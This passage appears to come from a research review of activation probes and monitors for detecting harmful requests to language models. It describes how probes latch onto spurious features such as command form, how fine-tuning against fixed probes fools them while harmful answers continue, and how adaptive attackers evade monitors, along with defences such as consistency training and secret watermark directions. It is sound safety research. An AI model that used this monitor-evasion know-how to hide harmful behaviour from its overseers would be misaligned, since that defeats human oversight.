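$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the small changes an attacker may make. On ordinary pictures the feature usually points to the right label, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one.

On this account, the classifier has learned a genuine regularity. The main evidence, as summarised in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), is that classifiers trained on datasets containing only non-robust features can still perform well. That paper questions whether such features are really useful, so the account remains in dispute.

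The blunt command form of AdvBench requests is a comparable pattern, since anyone can rephrase a request without changing its harm. An attack that evaded the probe this way would show that the probe had used a poor feature, but the same hidden states might still contain a better one.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier uses a spurious feature even when the concept's own features predict the label perfectly. For example, suppose that hidden states have one coordinate for harm and one for command form. Harmful requests are at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and harmless ones are at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The harm coordinate alone sorts all four correctly, and the closest requests are 1 unit from the boundary. Weighting both coordinates equally, at about 0.71 each, increases that distance to 1.41 units, so a classifier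 that maximizes the distance also uses command form.

A support vector machine, the kind of probe Wang and colleagues used, would choose the second set of weights because it leaves the wider gap. If someone then rewrites the request at $(1,1)$ so that it moves to $(1,-2)$, its score becomes

$$0.71 \times 1 + 0.71 \times (-2) = -0.71$$

The change of form alone has carried the request to the harmless side.

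The comparison with images is imperfect. People can't see the difference between the original picture and the altered one, so they can be confident that the label should stay the same, but changes to a prompt are visible and can affect what the user seems to want. The brittleness may also be only in the probe. Researchers train the probe on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, while the model learned to refuse from different data, so a pattern that fools the probe won't necessarily fool the model.

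### Training models against their monitors

Information related to harm can outlast a monitor that no longer works. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with two models that readily answered harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction, and Mistral 7B v0.1, which had no training to refuse. The researchers trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. They then fine-tuned each model so that the probes would score its replies as harmless. If $z$ is a probe's score for a token, with positive scores meaning harmful, the penalty for that token is

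$$\max(0,\,1+z)$$

which reaches zero when the score falls to −1. A second term kept the models' answers to ordinary requests close to the originals.

When the probes stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The hidden states of harmful and harmless replies had moved in the same direction until both were on the harmless side, much like the uniform shift that steering produces. New probes trained on these models separated harmful from harmless replies about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. Someone who looked only at the old probes would have wrongly thought the models no longer represented harm.

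When the researchers updated the probes throughout training, the models gave far fewer harmful answers, and new probes could still separate harmful from harmless replies about as well. On an independent dataset, the probes' AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99, although the harmless half of that dataset came from Alpaca.

The new probes may have detected something less than a judgement of harm. They were tested on replies that the retrained models hadn't written. In the main test, these replies came from an existing collection, and the researchers had sampled the harmful and harmless ones separately, so the two groups could differ in topic as well as harm. The probes might therefore have been able to separate them even if the models represented only a text's topic.

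In one example, the retrained Llama reinterpreted a harmful request as a request for a dessert recipe. A new probe scored the recipe as harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this to mean that the harmful concept is still detectable. The probe might instead be responding to a word that appears in many harmful texts, or the hidden state at that word might still contain information from the original request. Putting the same recipe after an innocent request would help separate these explanations.

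The results are evidence that these probes didn't mainly track refusal. At the selected stages of training, the models refused outright in at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts. They more often changed the subject, wrote something with no usable instructions or produced broken text. Removing refusal directions from the retrained models changed their harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the same procedure raised the score of an ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. But both models began with little or no tendency to refuse, so it isn't surprising that they rarely refused.

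The best version of the method also kept harmfulness scores low under two standard attacks. The researchers caution that these results can't establish that the models are secure, because neither attack was adaptive, meaning designed to target the probe training.

### A defence tested by trained attackers

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did run adaptive tests, on five open reasoning models. Their method trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain one. It uses about 100 pairs of requests per model, each consisting of a plain harmful request $x$ and a disguised version $x'$. The training penalty is

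$$L = \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_t^{l}(x') - \tilde h_t^{l}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the hidden state of the original model and $h$ that of the model in training. The sum covers every layer $l$ but only the final tokens that the two prompts have in common. These are usually about six template tokens around the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Training therefore pulls the hidden states just before the reply towards those that the plain request produces.

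The researchers compared this with output consistency training, which teaches the model to answer the disguised request with the text it originally wrote for the plain one. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model | Undefended | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
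|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 |

Output consistency training stopped every jailbreak in a fixed set against Phi-4 Reasoning, while 1% got past activation consistency training. Activation consistency training did better against a trained attacker, so the fixed set alone would have given a misleading comparison.

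Activation consistency training is clearly the better defence here, but not necessarily because the models recognise harm better. It copies hidden states from just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that states mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Copying states that lead to refusal would protect a model just as well as copying states that represent the request as harmful.

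Shah, Brinkmann and Angell found a direction that supports this reading by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states at the shared tokens. In Qwen3 8B, adding this direction at high strength made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the trained model comply with most of them. Adding it at moderate strength caused almost no refusals of benign requests, but the rate rose to about 21% at the highest strength. The defence therefore works largely through something that behaves like a refusal direction.

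All five trained models also still refused at least 98% of jailbreaks when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that refusal in ordinary reasoning models depends on the chain of thought as well as the prompt. After activation consistency training, the prompt seems to determine refusal before any reasoning begins.

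The training could also have taught the models to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. Its benign examples were plain Alpaca instructions and included no harmless requests written as jailbreaks, so nothing in the training discouraged such refusals. As with HARC and Gao and colleagues' defence, improved resistance doesn't show which property the training strengthened. The researchers also warn that attackers with full access to a model might still bypass the defence.

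### Robustness from a secret direction

Activation watermarking goes a step further and uses a direction that has no meaning until training gives it one. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, choose a random direction $w$ for each monitored layer and keep it secret. They fine-tune the model so that its hidden states point along $w$ when a reply breaks the provider's policy and the opposite way when it doesn't. The monitor then measures

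$$c = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

for each token of the reply and combines the values across layers. It raises an alarm if their weighted average passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 1% of harmless replies trigger one.

The researchers tested the watermark monitor on Qwen2.5 7B alongside an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. Under an ordinary persona attack, the probe missed 75% of harmful replies and the watermark monitor missed 68%. When attackers knew how each monitor worked but not the secret directions, the probe's miss rate rose to 93% and the watermark monitor's fell to 37%. Attackers can train their own copy of the probe and find much the same direction, but they can't recover the watermark monitor's directions that way because those are random.

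The 37% figure makes the monitor look more robust than it is, because an attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the ordinary attack, which the monitor missed 68% of the time. The attackers also couldn't query the monitor, and Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can.

Still, the comparison shows that robustness can come from secrecy. The two monitors learned from the same labels, so better information about harm probably doesn't explain the gap. However, only the watermark involved retraining the model. In a cleaner comparison between monitors with different secret directions, prompts chosen for evading one monitor evaded the others only 24% to 59% of the time.

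In another experiment with the method, unrelated to harm, Aremu and colleagues trained a model to memorise secrets about 20 invented entities and assigned each entity a random direction. When a reply disclosed a secret, they could use these directions to identify the entity correctly 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Training can evidently tie a direction to almost any category of text, so a direction that reliably signals harmful replies need not have been the model's own concept of harm.

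Keeping the direction secret doesn't stop every attack, because some attacks that work against one direction also work against another. Aremu and colleagues think these attacks produce replies with a weak watermark whatever the direction. Perhaps the retrained model doesn't detect these replies as violations at all. If so, a new secret direction wouldn't help, and the model would have to get better at detecting harmful content.

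### What each account predicts

A monitor's success or failure doesn't by itself show whether it tracks harm, so adaptive tests are most informative when researchers also record whether the model still labels the request harmful, whether it refuses, and whether the change that got past the monitor had anything to do with harm. Testing on new datasets is a separate check, because probes can fail on unfamiliar requests even when nobody is trying to evade them.

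| If the boundary tracks | Ordinary jailbreaks | Adaptive tests | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the world | Requests stay on the harmful side whatever the disguise | Evasion is difficult and mostly needs changes that would also mislead a careful reader | Harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, though the threshold may need adjusting |
| The model's judgement of harm | Requests cross only if the disguise changes the model's judgement | When the monitor fails, the model also calls the request harmless if asked | The monitor makes the same mistakes as the model's own judgement |
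| The decision to refuse | Requests cross whenever the model is going to answer | Any attack that gets an answer also gets past the monitor | The monitor flags whatever the model refuses, including harmless requests |
| Wording | Requests cross when the disguise replaces the original wording, and may stay when it keeps that wording | Changes of phrasing with no bearing on harm are enough for evasion | The monitor misses harmful requests in unfamiliar styles and flags harmless ones in familiar styles |
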